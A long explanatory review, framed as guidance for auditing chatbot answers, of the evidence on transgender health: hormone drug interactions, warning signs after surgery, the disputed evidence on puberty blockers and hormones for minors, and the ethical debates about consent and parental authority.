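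Progesterone is more openly disputed. Some transgender women take it in the hope of better breast growth, mood, sleep or sexual desire, and some report that it works. Hembree found no well-designed studies and called the question open because the evidence neither showed nor ruled out an effect on breast growth. Thomas and colleagues cite a recent study in which adding progesterone may have improved patients' satisfaction, but that finding doesn't show an effect on breast growth.

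### Medicines that interact with hormones

Pharmacists usually agree on how a drug interaction works and what the patient should do, but they are often less sure how large the effect will be.

The liver breaks down oestradiol with enzymes, and CYP3A4 is one of the main ones. Some drugs make the liver produce more of these enzymes, including the tuberculosis drug rifampicin, the epilepsy drugs carbamazepine and phenytoin, and the herbal remedy St John's wort. Oestradiol then leaves the body faster, and its level falls over the next week or two. If a woman asks whether carbamazepine will affect her oestrogen, a chatbot should say that it may weaken the hormone's effect, that she should tell whoever prescribes her hormones, and that a blood test can show whether the dose needs to change. It should also say that her oestradiol level will rise again if she later stops carbamazepine. If it tells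 her that there is no interaction, she may put up with hot flushes and stalled physical changes without knowing why. A wrong answer is more serious if she has had her testicles removed, because her body then makes very little sex hormone, and a long shortage weakens bone.

Efavirenz, an older HIV drug, has the same effect on liver enzymes. *The Effect of Efavirenz on Estradiol Metabolism in Transgender Women* comes from a clinic in Albany, New York, that had treated more than 400 transgender people, 22 of them with HIV. The clinic usually prescribes 4 to 6 mg of oral oestradiol a day. In about 15% of the women, the level stays below target and the clinic considers 8 mg. Efavirenz probably doesn't explain most of these cases, because few of the clinic's patients had HIV. A low result therefore doesn't prove an interaction, and a patient may need tests before and after starting the new drug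 to show whether there is one. How far oestradiol falls depends on the drug, the doses and perhaps whether the oestrogen comes as a tablet or a patch.

Lamotrigine, which treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder, interacts with oestrogen the other way round. Oestrogen speeds up glucuronidation, in which the liver attaches a sugar-like molecule to the drug so that the body can get rid of it. A woman who starts oestrogen while on a stable dose of lamotrigine may begin to have seizures again, or relapse into depression. If she stops oestrogen suddenly, lamotrigine can build up and cause dizziness, double vision and unsteadiness. She needs to tell the doctor who prescribes the lamotrigine before she starts or stops oestrogen, and that doctor may want to measure her levels. In studies of combined contraceptive pills containing ethinyloestradiol, lamotrigine levels fell by about half, but researchers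 know less about the effect of the oestradiol that transgender women take. A chatbot is therefore right to warn her about the interaction, but it overstates the evidence if it says her levels will fall by 50%.

Spironolactone is risky alongside anything else that raises potassium. Common examples are blood-pressure drugs such as ramipril and losartan, potassium supplements, salt substitutes made from potassium chloride, and trimethoprim, an antibiotic for bladder infections. The drugs reduce how much potassium the kidneys remove, while the supplements and salt substitutes add more. The usual dose in transition care is 100 to 300 mg a day, which *Review of adult gender transition medications* notes is above the range for heart failure or high blood pressure. The review's reassurance about most transgender women applies less to a 60-year-old with poor kidney function who also takes ramipril.

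If a patient on spironolactone asks whether she can take trimethoprim, the safe answer is to check first with a doctor or pharmacist, who may choose another antibiotic or arrange a prompt potassium test. Both drugs can raise potassium, and the first symptom of a very high level can be a dangerous heart rhythm. Cardiologists deliberately prescribe spironolactone with other drugs that raise potassium, such as ramipril, to people with heart failure and test their blood, so it would be wrong to say as a general rule that such drugs must never be combined. Specialists may differ about which patients can take these combinations safely.

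Some transgender women fear that HIV-prevention pills, known as PrEP, will weaken their hormones, or that hormones will stop the pills from working. In an early trial, iPrEx, transgender women who received the pills caught HIV about as often as those who received a placebo. But researchers found no trace of the drug in the blood of the women who had become infected while assigned to the pills when they tested them around the time of diagnosis, which points more to missed doses than to a clash with hormones. Later, much smaller studies measured drug levels directly. In a Thai study, hormones lowered the level of tenofovir, one of the two drugs in the pills, by somewhat more than a tenth, and the pills did not noticeably change oestradiol levels.

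A person can take daily PrEP and hormones together, and shouldn't stop either for fear of an interaction. A chatbot that warns of a serious interaction could lead someone to stop taking PrEP and catch HIV. There is less evidence on whether people who take oestrogen can rely on PrEP taken only around the time of sex, a schedule that works for many men, so an auditor should score that question separately.

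### Recovery after surgery

A newly built vagina tends to narrow as scar tissue contracts. Patients keep it open by regularly inserting a smooth rod called a dilator. People who find this painful or tedious will ask whether they have to continue. They do, and Hembree tells clinicians to strongly remind patients to keep dilating, because it maintains both depth and width. Someone who stops in the first few months because a chatbot called dilation optional may lose depth that only another operation can restore.

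The dilation timetable varies between surgeons. Many start patients on several sessions a day soon after removing the surgical packing, then reduce this over the following year to perhaps one session a week. Others use different intervals, dilator sizes and session lengths. Auditors should not mark a reply wrong for giving one hospital's schedule instead of another's, but a good reply also includes advice to follow the patient's own surgeon's instructions. It should also include a question about which operation she had, because some people choose a version that creates the outer genitals without a vaginal canal and do not need to dilate.

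There is far less room for variation over the signs that a patient needs urgent help. After genital surgery these include:

- bleeding that soaks through a pad within an hour or doesn't slow under firm pressure;
- a fever with spreading redness, pus or worsening pain, which suggests infection;
- being unable to pass urine, or a catheter that has stopped draining;
- gas or stool coming out of the vagina, which suggests a fistula, an abnormal opening from the rectum;
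- a new penis that turns pale, blue or cold, because the flap may be losing its blood supply and surgeons may have only hours to save it.

The classic emergency after chest surgery is one side that swells quickly and becomes tight and painful. Blood is probably collecting under the skin, and the surgeon may have to operate again to drain it. Fever and spreading redness are also warning signs. After any of these operations, sudden breathlessness or chest pain may mean a clot in the lungs, and the patient should call an ambulance. A painful, swollen calf needs same-day assessment because it may contain a clot that hasn't yet travelled to the lungs. A chatbot that offers general reassurance about swelling or discomfort without mentioning these signs could lead someone to seek care too late for treatment to work.

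Surgeons disagree more about the small details of aftercare, such as when to shower, how long to wear a compression vest and when to lift a suitcase. Some changes look worse than they are, such as a dark crust on a grafted nipple, and surgeons differ on which of these they want reported the same day. An auditor who includes such questions has to accept a range of answers.

Doctors disagree about whether patients should stop oestrogen before an operation. Surgery and oestrogen both raise the risk of clots, so many surgeons have told patients to stop for a few weeks beforehand. Others let them continue, because stopping can cause hot flushes and low mood, and they doubt that it prevents many clots. Part of the old fear of clots came from ethinyloestradiol. Hembree cites a later study from several countries with only 10 clots among 1,073 people, which is reassuring about modern hormones in general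 but doesn't settle what happens in the weeks around surgery. Hembree and Cohen-Kettenis set no rule on stopping, and advise the prescribing doctors to decide with the surgeon. It is settled, however, that a patient should not decide alone, especially if she takes lamotrigine, since stopping oestrogen could raise her lamotrigine level just before the operation.

Patients also need to know which organs they still have. Surgeons leave the prostate in place when they build a vagina, so a transgender woman can still get prostate cancer. A transgender man who has kept his cervix needs cervical screening, and some breast tissue can remain after a mastectomy. In England, the health service sends screening invitations based on the sex marker on a patient's record, so people who change theirs can stop getting invitations they need. Silver and colleagues checked records at two practices and found a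 cervical screening reminder for only 6 of 28 patients who needed one, and a note that the patient had a prostate for 4 of 32. A chatbot that wrongly tells a transgender woman she no longer has a prostate would compound these omissions.

How to interpret a transgender woman's prostate test is less settled. The usual test measures PSA, a protein from the prostate, and doctors often investigate when it reaches 4.0 ng/mL. Oestrogen treatment appears to lower PSA, so she might have cancer even if her result is below that level. Thomas and colleagues mention a proposed cut-off of 1.0 ng/mL for transgender women but call for more research before anyone relies on it.

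## Questions on which the evidence is disputed: puberty blockers and hormones for minors

Whether puberty blockers help depends on which outcome is being measured. Experts agree that blockers stop puberty but disagree about whether they relieve distress, and hardly anyone has studied their effect on fertility. A chatbot can be right about one outcome and wrong about another in the same reply, so an auditor has to score its claims about each outcome separately.

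### The York and McMaster reviews

People on all sides cite two sets of systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every relevant study and judge what they find by rules set in advance. NHS England paid for one set, by the University of York, to inform the Cass Review. In *Interventions to suppress puberty in adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence*, Taylor, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) found 50 studies of puberty blockers published up to April 2022. They scored each study on an adapted Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, a checklist for how researchers chose patients, compared groups and followed people up. One study was high quality (more than 75% of the available points), 25 were moderate and 24 were low (50% or less). They left the low-quality studies out of their summary of the results.

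The other set comes from McMaster University in Canada, where several of GRADE's developers work. *Puberty blockers for gender dysphoria in youth* (2025) covers 10 studies of people under 26. Three compared patients on blockers with patients not on them, and seven measured the same patients before and after treatment. The McMaster team rated the evidence on gender dysphoria, depression, bone density and overall functioning as very low certainty.

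The York scores rate how well researchers carried out each study, while McMaster's GRADE ratings describe how much confidence to place in the combined estimate for one outcome. Several moderate-quality studies can still provide only very low-certainty evidence if they are small and have no comparison group. If a chatbot reports that the York team found "moderate-certainty evidence", an auditor can mark the answer wrong for confusing the two scales, without judging the treatment.

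### Findings by outcome

Blockers stop puberty, and this part of the question is settled. Taylor and colleagues found consistent evidence for the effect, and periods stopped completely in all three studies that measured this.

**Distress and depression.** Two before-and-after studies of blockers, one with 44 British patients and one with 70 Dutch patients, found no change in gender dysphoria. Blockers may not relieve dysphoria, or they may have kept it from getting worse, which was one of the aims of the Dutch clinicians who developed the treatment. Neither study had an untreated group, so the results can't show which explanation is right. Emotional and behavioural problems in general eased in the Dutch patients but stayed the same in the British ones. Only the Dutch study measured depression and anxiety separately, and it found that symptoms of depression decreased but anxiety did not change.

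Only one study in the York review tried to compare blockers with psychological support alone. Both groups improved during the first six months, when all the patients had only support. One group then added blockers and had improved further at 12 and 18 months, while the other kept its earlier gain but did not improve further. This is weak evidence for blockers, because the study was small and the comparison group was made up of patients the clinic had not considered ready for blockers, who may have had more serious problems to begin with.

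**Suicidality.** Only two of the studies that Taylor and colleagues summarised measured suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and they don't support a conclusion. In a later American study, patients who had taken blockers reported fewer suicidal thoughts, but the difference disappeared when the researchers analysed the data differently. A newer review by the NHMRC, Australia's national medical research council, is slightly more favourable. According to Head Topics' *NHMRC interim advice says puberty blockers can remain an option*, the reviewers think blockers may reduce suicidal behaviour. *No evidence?*, from Gender Clinic News, a newsletter that opposes the treatment, reports that the NHMRC rated its certainty about suicide prevention as very low.

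Deaths by suicide are too rare for studies of this size to detect an effect. Genspect NZ, a campaign group that wants tighter restrictions, points to a 2024 review by Louis Appleby, a British suicide researcher. Appleby examined the claim that suicides among patients of England's main youth gender clinic had soared after it restricted blockers. He counted five deaths in the three years before and seven in the three years after, which does not support the claim. A difference of two deaths could easily be chance, so the review doesn't rule out an effect of blockers on suicide.

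**Bone density and height.** Several studies found that bone density fell during treatment, and some patients grew more slowly than expected. Teenagers normally build bone quickly during puberty, so a patient on blockers can fall behind their peers without losing bone. The McMaster team rated the bone evidence as very low certainty, while Taylor and colleagues called it consistent and of moderate quality. The NHMRC found no eligible studies of fractures. The evidence therefore supports a chatbot answer that patients' bones tend to fall behind their peers' during treatment, but not one that blockers cause fractures later in life.

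**Cognition.** Only three of the 50 studies in the York review measured thinking or brain development, and Taylor and colleagues drew no conclusion from them. The Australian professional association for transgender health, AusPATH (2024), says that blockers do not appear to worsen everyday thinking or school results. Both statements can be true, because a few small studies can show no sign of harm without ruling it out.

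**Fertility and genital development.** One study in the York review measured fertility, and it did not separate the effects of blockers from those of the hormones that followed. Doctors agree that eggs and sperm don't mature while a patient takes blockers, and that someone who starts early in puberty and moves straight on to hormones may therefore never produce usable ones. There is better evidence that transgender girls who start early tend to need a more invasive vaginoplasty, because less skin has grown, and that transgender boys who start early are less likely to need a mastectomy. Gender Clinic News reports that the NHMRC found, with moderate certainty, that early treatment leaves the adult penis about 3.3 cm shorter than the usual 12.8 cm.

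**Regret.** Nearly everyone who starts blockers goes on to hormones. Some people take this as a sign that clinics choose their patients well, others that blockers make it harder to change course. Evidence on regret mostly comes from patients who took hormones. Gender Clinic News' *An illusion that demands sacrifice* criticises a follow-up of young people treated at a Texas clinic, in which 360 of 372 (97%) said hormones had been the right decision. The researchers had sent out 698 surveys, and 297 people never replied. If all 297 regretted treatment, the share who were satisfied would fall to 54%, and if none did, it would rise to 98%. Both extremes are implausible, but the reported 97% is close to the top of the range.

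### Hormones

The evidence on testosterone and oestrogen for adolescents is somewhat more encouraging. *Masculinising and feminising hormone interventions for adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence* (Taylor, Mitchell and Hall, 2024), the York team's second review, covers 53 studies, of which one was high quality and 33 were moderate quality. Patients' mental health tended to improve over the first year. But most of the studies included people who had already taken blockers, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two treatments. McMaster's hormone review covers 24 studies and rates most of the evidence as low or very low certainty.

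One of the best-known studies, published by Chen and colleagues in 2023, followed 315 Americans aged 12 to 20 for two years after they started hormones. On average, depression and anxiety eased a little and life satisfaction rose. The improvement was clear in transgender boys but not in transgender girls. Two participants died by suicide. Supporters can point to the average improvement, but because the study had no untreated group, critics can reply that some of it might have happened without hormones.

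### Where medical bodies stand

Bodies that have read much the same studies give very different advice. WPATH, the Endocrine Society and the American Academy of Pediatrics support blockers for some adolescents. So do France's paediatric endocrinologists and a joint guideline from medical societies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The Cass Review recommended blockers only within research, and England's health service stopped prescribing them routinely in 2024. The US Department of Health and Human Services published the most critical review in May 2025. Its *Supplement to Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria*, published that November, contains comments from outside reviewers and the department's replies.

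| Body | Advice on blockers for minors |
|---|---|
| WPATH, SOC-8 (2022) | For adolescents who meet its criteria, once puberty has begun; no minimum age |
| Endocrine Society (2017, under revision) | Suggested once puberty has begun; weak recommendation, low certainty |
| AAP (2018, reaffirmed 2023) | Supports access |
| French paediatric endocrinologists (2024) | An option once puberty has begun, after assessment |
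| German-language guideline (2025) | Case by case, after assessment by specialists from several fields |
| NHMRC (November 2026, interim) | Conditional recommendation in favour |
| Cass Review (2024) and NHS England | Only in research |
| HHS (2025) | Not ethically justified, though it isn't a clinical guideline |

In its 2026 advice, Australia's NHMRC says clinicians can consider blockers for a young person who has started puberty and wants them, even if the patient isn't distressed, as long as the family and clinicians share the decision. *Landmark review backs puberty blockers for Australian youth* (Wisbey, 2026) describes the advice as interim, with full guidelines due in 2028. The advice does not bind the states, and QNews' *Australia's peak medical research body backs puberty blockers for trans youth* notes that Queensland and the Northern Territory have stopped their public health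 services from offering the treatment to new patients.

In February 2026 the American Society of Plastic Surgeons advised its members to delay transition surgery until a patient is at least 19. Later that year the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an article by Kathleen McDeavitt, a psychiatrist who worked on the HHS review. She called the existing studies "methodologically fragile", according to Angelus News' *New England Journal of Medicine publishes article against gender interventions for minors*. McDeavitt also complained that the plastic surgeons were the exception and that most US medical organisations still refused to acknowledge how weak the evidence was, which suggests that the AAP and its allies had not changed their minds.

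New Zealand's High Court overturned a government ban on new prescriptions of puberty blockers in October 2026. The Otago Daily Times' *Puberty blocker restrictions for gender-diverse youth overturned by High Court* reports that the judge saw a rational basis for some restrictions but considered a complete ban disproportionate. Genspect NZ objects that the court never properly tested the claims about suicide. This objection has some force as a comment on the evidence, because a judge reviewing a regulation mainly asks whether ministers acted lawfully.

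### Why the same studies lead to different advice

Reviewers disagree about which studies to count. An earlier systematic review found some evidence that blockers improve mental health, while Taylor and colleagues found no consistent benefit. They suggest that their own exclusions may explain the difference, because they had rated eight of the 12 studies with psychological results as low quality. Including weak studies gives a reviewer more data but also more misleading results, and excluding them may leave very little evidence. In the SOC-8 chapter on adolescents, WPATH says there were too few studies for a systematic review and relies on a narrative summary instead. Critics question this reasoning because other teams have carried out several such reviews.

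However, bodies that agree about the certainty of the evidence still give opposite advice, so the choice of studies doesn't fully explain the disagreement. GRADE leaves the panel to decide whether to recommend a treatment when certainty is low. Using GRADE, the NHMRC rated the overall certainty as low and made a conditional recommendation in favour. It argues that low certainty leaves the size of the benefits and harms in doubt, but doesn't determine whether a doctor should offer a treatment. HHS looked at similar evidence and concluded that doctors should not expose healthy bodies to known risks for an unproven benefit.

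In August 2025, Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's creators, and several colleagues who had worked on the McMaster reviews said it was "unconscionable" to forbid the care because the evidence for it was of low certainty. People who want bans often cite these reviews. The statement doesn't change the reviews' ratings of the evidence, but a chatbot that cites them as a recommendation against treatment misrepresents them.

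Experts also disagree about what to compare treatment with. Critics accuse HHS of treating the absence of treatment as harmless. The American Psychiatric Association, which reviewed the HHS report, said the report examined the harms of intervening but not those of withholding care, such as depression and social withdrawal. The NHMRC likewise says that waiting while puberty continues can damage a young person's health. Others reply that puberty is normal development and that anyone who wants to interrupt it must prove the benefit. The dispute is partly about values but also about facts, since nobody knows how most of these patients would fare without blockers.

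Psychotherapy is the usual alternative, and the evidence for it is no better. Johan Bester, a medical ethicist whose comments on the HHS report were mostly favourable, lists among the report's findings that no compelling studies show psychotherapy relieves gender dysphoria. He adds that therapy helps with psychiatric distress in general and probably carries little risk. A chatbot that calls blockers unproven but recommends psychotherapy as the evidence-based treatment for gender dysphoria would be holding the two treatments to different standards.

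### Whether a trial is possible

A randomised trial would answer some of these questions, but it would be hard to run. Patients and doctors would soon know who was taking the real drug, because puberty would stop in one group and carry on in the other. Patients' expectations could then affect how they describe their mood. Patients who don't get blockers might also drop out or buy them online. Some clinicians think it would be wrong to withhold a treatment they believe works, while opponents of blockers think it would be wrong to give them to anyone.

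Trials of hormones are easier to run in adults. Researchers in Australia randomly assigned 64 adults who wanted testosterone to start at once or wait three months, which was no longer than the normal waiting list. Dysphoria, depression and suicidal thoughts decreased in those who started at once. This is useful evidence about the short-term effects of testosterone in adults, but doctors can't assume that a different drug would have the same effects on 12-year-olds.

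The UK is trying to run a trial of puberty blockers called PATHWAYS, led by King's College London. Researchers planned to recruit about 226 people aged 10 to almost 16 and randomly assign them to start blockers immediately or a year later. The Independent's *Clinical trial into puberty blockers paused after ‘new concerns’ from regulator* quotes Hilary Cass, who led the Cass Review, as saying that a trial was "the only way forward" because the evidence was very weak and some clinicians and families passionately believed in the treatment. The author J. K. Rowling called the trial an unethical experiment on children who can't give meaningful consent.

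The government paused preparations for the PATHWAYS trial on 20 February 2026 (Department of Health and Social Care, *PATHWAYS clinical trial paused following new MHRA advice*, 2026) after the medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), raised concerns about the participants' wellbeing. In its letter to King's College London, the MHRA asked for a minimum age of 14 because the risk of long-term biological harm was still "unquantified". It said that later trials might include younger patients if the first went well.

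By June the researchers had revised their plan. *NHS puberty blocker study sets minimum ages for trans young people* (Sugg, 2026) reports that the new plan added safeguards and set a starting date of 1 August. *Puberty-blockers age plan blasted* (Evangelicals Now, 2026) reports that the minimum age is now 11, a year older than originally planned but three years younger than the regulator had asked for. Cass still supported the trial and called it essential to reduce harm (Wetherill, 2026, *Hilary Cass says Pathways trial crucial for children's health*).

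Campaigners then challenged the trial in court, but a High Court judge rejected their challenge on 31 July (Wetherill, 2026, *Puberty blockers trial can go ahead as court throws out challenge*). *High Court refuses to stop puberty blocker trial despite child safety concerns*, from the Christian Institute, which opposes the trial, describes the decision more narrowly as the refusal of an emergency injunction. Under either description, the researchers could go ahead. They plan to follow participants for two years, so the main results cannot arrive before late 2028, even if recruitment began on time. Those results should show whether starting blockers sooner improves wellbeing over that period. They will provide little evidence about fertility or fractures, and none about people who never take blockers.

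### Criticism of the Cass Review

Soon after the Cass Review appeared, people falsely claimed online that it had thrown out 98% of the studies. The York team rated 60 of the 103 studies in its two reviews of blockers and hormones as moderate or high quality, which made them eligible for the summary. A few of the 60 then dropped out for other reasons, such as having mixed the results for blockers and hormones. The 98% figure seems to come from the 101 of 103 studies that were not rated high quality.

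A better criticism came from a group of American doctors and legal scholars, who argued in a 2024 paper for Yale's Integrity Project that the Cass Review held this field to a standard that much of children's medicine doesn't meet. Doctors routinely give children drugs that researchers have tested only in adults. British doctors and academics replied in *Archives of Disease in Childhood* that Cass never demanded randomised trials for everything, and that treatments with lasting effects on healthy adolescents need stronger evidence than most. The critics are right that weak evidence is common in paediatrics, but that doesn't make the evidence for blockers stronger.

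Researchers writing in *BMC Medical Research Methodology* in 2025 pointed out that the York team had registered one tool for judging study quality but used another, and that it had relied on a single search for all its reviews. Changing a tool after registration is a real weakness because it lets reviewers pick the one that suits them. In a long reply to critiques of the Cass Review, McDeavitt and two co-authors say that many of the critiques contain factual errors.

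The McMaster review used GRADE instead of the disputed scale and also found the evidence too weak for firm conclusions, which suggests that the choice of tool made little difference to the York team's main finding. But the review isn't fully independent of the wider dispute, because the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, which is sceptical of these treatments, funded it.

### Criticism of the US review

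HHS published its report without naming most of the authors. The American Psychiatric Association objected that readers couldn't judge their expertise or conflicts of interest. It also said HHS had not clearly explained how it chose and assessed studies, and had not consulted patients, families or the clinicians who treat them. The association said the report used the Cass Review selectively, since Cass had written that for some young people "the best outcome will be transition".

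HHS named nine contributors in November 2025, including a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, two psychiatrists, an endocrinologist and a specialist in evidence review. Five disclosed payments for legal work or expert testimony related to the subject. One works for the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, which had funded the McMaster reviews. Naming the contributors resolved the complaint about anonymity but gave critics new reasons to doubt their neutrality. Similar doubts could apply to guideline authors who earn their living by providing the treatment.

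The criticism of the methods is harder to assess. HHS based its evidence chapter on existing systematic reviews and did not run a new search for every individual study, which explains why it doesn't list selection criteria as Taylor and colleagues do. Bester called the work methodologically rigorous and thought its main conclusions were correct. HHS had invited the AAP and the Endocrine Society to review the report, and both declined. The AAP had condemned it within hours of publication. The two groups' refusal to review the report is not evidence for or against its accuracy, but it deprived readers of a detailed exchange between the two sides.

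The safest findings to use in an answer key are those that these reports' opponents also accept. HHS, the Cass Review and the NHMRC all agree that the evidence for a mental health benefit from blockers is weak, but they disagree about what a doctor should do given that evidence. An auditor could fairly mark a chatbot wrong for saying that strong evidence shows blockers cure depression, or that research has proved them useless.

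### A disputed question about adults: oestrogen and stroke

Experts also disagree about some effects of treatment in adults, such as whether oestrogen raises transgender women's risk of stroke. Researchers in Amsterdam reported in 2019 that strokes were about 1.8 times as common among 2,517 transgender women who had taken hormones as among men of the same age in the general population, and 2.4 times as common as among women. A similarly sized American study from 2018 found roughly equal rates overall, but a higher rate in the women who had started oestrogen during the study.

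Several things could explain the difference. The Dutch team couldn't adjust for smoking, which causes strokes and may have been more common among the patients. Some of the patients had taken ethinyloestradiol, the older drug linked to blood clots. The way patients take oestrogen may also matter, because the liver processes tablets before they reach the rest of the body and makes more clotting proteins as a result. Patches largely avoid this, so many doctors prefer them for older patients, though no large trial has compared strokes in transgender women using tablets and patches.

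A good reply would tell the 55-year-old that oestrogen may raise her risk, that nobody knows by how much with modern treatment, and that she should ask her doctor about patches. It would also tell her to stop smoking if she smokes and to have her blood pressure checked. An auditor can score these last two pieces of advice normally because they are settled, but should deduct marks if a chatbot gives a precise figure for her extra risk without mentioning the uncertainty.

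## Questions on which values are disputed, and questions that mix facts with values

Better studies could end some of the arguments about puberty blockers and hormones. But others would probably continue even if researchers had followed thousands of 14-year-olds with gender dysphoria to the age of 30 and knew exactly how they fared with and without treatment.

| Out of every 100, at age 30 | Treated at 14 | Not treated before 18 |
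|---|---|---|
| Free of serious distress | 75 | 50 |
| Infertile | 40 | 2 |
| Regret the decision | 5 | 5 |

A 14-year-old much like these patients now asks for treatment. For every 100 patients, treatment frees 25 more from serious distress and leaves 38 more infertile. If infertility is w times as bad as lasting distress, treatment does more good than harm only when 38 × w is less than 25, so w must be below about 0.66. One mother might put w at 0.3 because her child could adopt, and another might put it at 1. Neither is wrong about the facts, and further research could not settle which number to use.

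The regret figures are equal, but people may not agree that they cancel out. Someone who holds doctors more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent will give more weight to the five who regret treatment. The table also can't show whether the patient, her parents or the government should choose w.

Real disputes may be even harder to settle. Park (2026), in *Learning from Trump's Failure*, claims that the Trump administration opposed this care before it looked for scientific reasons and would keep opposing it without them. That is a critic's guess about motives. Keyes and Dietz (2024), in *Values and Evidence in Gender-Affirming Care*, describe the two sides as having different starting points. Supporters tend to want research that improves the care, while opponents want research to determine whether anyone should offer it. A good trial would still change many minds,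 especially among parents and doctors who are unsure now.

### Whether an adolescent can decide

Doctors usually say that a patient can consent if she understands the information, appreciates what it means for her, and can reason about the options and communicate a choice. Jorgensen, Athéa and Masson (2024), in *Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria and the Child's Right*, doubt that many children meet this standard for puberty blockers. They cite interviews in which Dutch clinicians doubted that most 11-year-olds could appreciate the future consequences of treatment, or that children of 12 or 13 could imagine what infertility means. One young woman who had stopped blockers in her late teens now wanted children, and questioned whether she had been able to make the decision.

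Lee (2025), in *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, replies that most adolescents in the research show all four abilities, including when deciding about blockers, and that many describe weighing that decision carefully. One of the Dutch clinicians also pointed out that people's wishes about having children can change between the ages of 30 and 35. Few adults could consent to anything if they had to know what they would want in 20 years.

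Researchers can test how well a 13-year-old explains a risk, but they can't measure how much understanding is enough to consent to puberty blockers. English judges have disagreed about this. *Transgender children and young people* explains that in Gillick, a 1985 case, the House of Lords allowed a child under 16 to consent if she has enough understanding and intelligence. The High Court applied that rule to blockers in Bell in 2020. According to *The Requirement for Trans and Gender Diverse Youth to Seek Court Approval*, the court required a child to also understand the hormones that might follow, including their effects on fertility, sexual function and lifelong relationships, and thought that children under 16 were unlikely to be able to do so. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision and left the judgement to be made case by case.

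People who agree that a teenager has capacity can still disagree about whether she should have the final say. Florence Ashley, a legal scholar whom both Jorgensen and Lee discuss, argues that nobody is better placed than the patient to make a decision so close to her identity, even if she lacks full capacity. *Minors Lack the Autonomy to Consent to Gender-Affirming Care* (2024) argues instead that a minor's best interests must come first. Ashley's argument is strong on what the patient feels now, which parents and judges can only learn from her, but weaker on what she will feel at 30, which she has no special way of knowing.

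### Keeping a child's future open

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced the "right to an open future" in 1980, in response to a Supreme Court ruling that let Amish parents take their children out of school early. He thought this narrowed the children's choice of careers and ways of life. He argued that adults hold some rights in trust for a child, and that they violate these rights if they close off important options before the child is old enough to choose.

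Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that doctors should delay medical transition until adulthood. Fertility is the clearest example of their reasoning. In studies they cite, 49–67% of transgender-identifying adolescents wanted children one day, but fewer than 5% of American adolescents on blockers or hormones had tried to freeze eggs or sperm.

Lee also starts from Feinberg but reaches the opposite conclusion. Untreated puberty deepens the voice and changes the jaw, or causes breasts to grow, and surgery can undo only some of this. Puberty is usually over by 18, so a rule that makes everyone wait until then removes the option of blockers. Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge this argument but say it assumes blockers are low-risk and improve later life, which the evidence hasn't shown.

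Philosophers read Feinberg's "right to an open future" in two ways, and neither would settle the argument even if the evidence did show this. On a strong reading, adults must keep open every option the future adult might want, which is impossible here because treating and waiting each close some options. On a moderate reading, adults need only protect the vital options, but somebody then has to decide whether having a biological child is more vital than having a voice that never broke. Lee points out that only a minority of transgender adults want biological children, but that is weak evidence of what a particular 12-year-old will want.

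The decision whether to treat a teenager partly shapes who that teenager will become, so imagining what the future adult would say doesn't help much. In one small study that Jorgensen and colleagues cite, 11 of 15 people whom clinics had refused treatment as adolescents had found other ways to cope and did not regret going without. In another, transgender women who had transitioned as adults wished they had taken puberty blockers. A teenager could plausibly grow up content with either decision.

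### Parents and the state

Parents sometimes refuse a treatment that their child wants. The philosopher Priest, in *Transgender Children and the Right to Transition*, argues that adolescents should have a legal right to puberty blockers without their parents' approval, because parental authority does not include a right to harm a child severely or prevent standard medical care. Dubin, Lane and colleagues (2019), in *Medically assisted gender affirmation*, would let the state treat refusal as neglect in extreme cases. They rely on the paediatric ethicist Douglas Diekema's rule that the state may step in when refusal puts a child at significant risk of serious, preventable harm.

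*Decision-Making for Adolescents with Gender Dysphoria* replies that refusal doesn't by itself create a risk that serious and imminent. Parents may accept or decline treatments with similar risks for other conditions, so it would be unfair to take this decision away from them. The dispute is about facts as well as values, because Diekema's conditions also include proven efficacy, which is hard to claim for blockers when systematic reviews rate the evidence as weak.

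Bioethics Today's *Bans on Gender-Affirming Care for Minors Are Morally Wrong* points out that a ban takes effect precisely when the child, the parents and the clinicians all agree on treatment. When the state overrides a family in other cases, it is usually enforcing medical advice, as when Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a life-saving transfusion for a child. In *The Constitution, Parental Rights, and Transgender Treatment for Minors*, the legal scholar Epstein (2025) likewise thinks the right question is whether the state should displace the parents.

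The best argument for the state's authority is that parental consent doesn't make a treatment safe. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes Judge Jeffrey Sutton, who wrote that American states have long regulated or banned treatments they consider unsafe, for adults as well as children. If adults have no general right to a banned treatment, it is hard to see how they could have a right to get it for their children. This argument shows that a state may ban unsafe treatments, but not that puberty blockers are unsafe enough to ban.

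Few people apply a principle of parental authority consistently. *The Double-Edged Rhetoric of Parental Rights* (Keller, 2026) compares lawsuits against treatment bans with lawsuits against schools that support transgender pupils. Parents claim the same constitutional right in both, but they side with their child's wishes in the treatment cases and may not in the school cases. Someone who defers to parents in only one of these situations must be relying on another value, such as respect for the child's wishes or a belief about which outcome is good for the child.

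The US Supreme Court has faced a similar complaint. It upheld Tennessee's ban in 2025 after declining to hear the parents' claim, and Justice Elena Kagan contrasted this with the court's support for parental rights in a later case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Court rulings determine who may decide in a given place, but people can accept a ruling as law and still think someone else should decide.

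### What the treatment is for

The Dutch clinicians who developed the treatment wanted to relieve distress. Gorin (2024), in *What Is the Aim of Pediatric "Gender-Affirming" Care?*, contrasts this aim with a newer one, giving patients the body they want, which some writers call their "embodiment goals". The choice of aim affects how people interpret a result. If a study finds that blockers stopped breast growth but left depression unchanged, the treatment has failed by the older aim but succeeded by the newer one.

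Ashley defends the newer aim by comparing transition care with contraception and abortion. Doctors don't require a woman to show that contraception will treat her depression. She wants to avoid pregnancy, and the drug works if she does. Gorin objects that satisfying a wish about one's body isn't health care in the conventional sense of treating or preventing illness. But doctors routinely prescribe contraception to healthy people, which is a problem for his objection. However, most contraception leaves fertility intact, and few doctors would sterilise a healthy 14-year-old who asked. Ashley's comparison shows that a treatment can be legitimate without curing an illness, but not how much risk a minor should take for one.

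Keyes and Dietz agree with Gorin that evidence alone can't settle this, but deny that the two aims, changing the body and relieving distress, are opposed. Transgender people ask for both, and WPATH's standards accept both. Accepting both is enough when a treatment achieves both, but if it achieves only one, doctors still have to decide which matters more.

### How much evidence is enough

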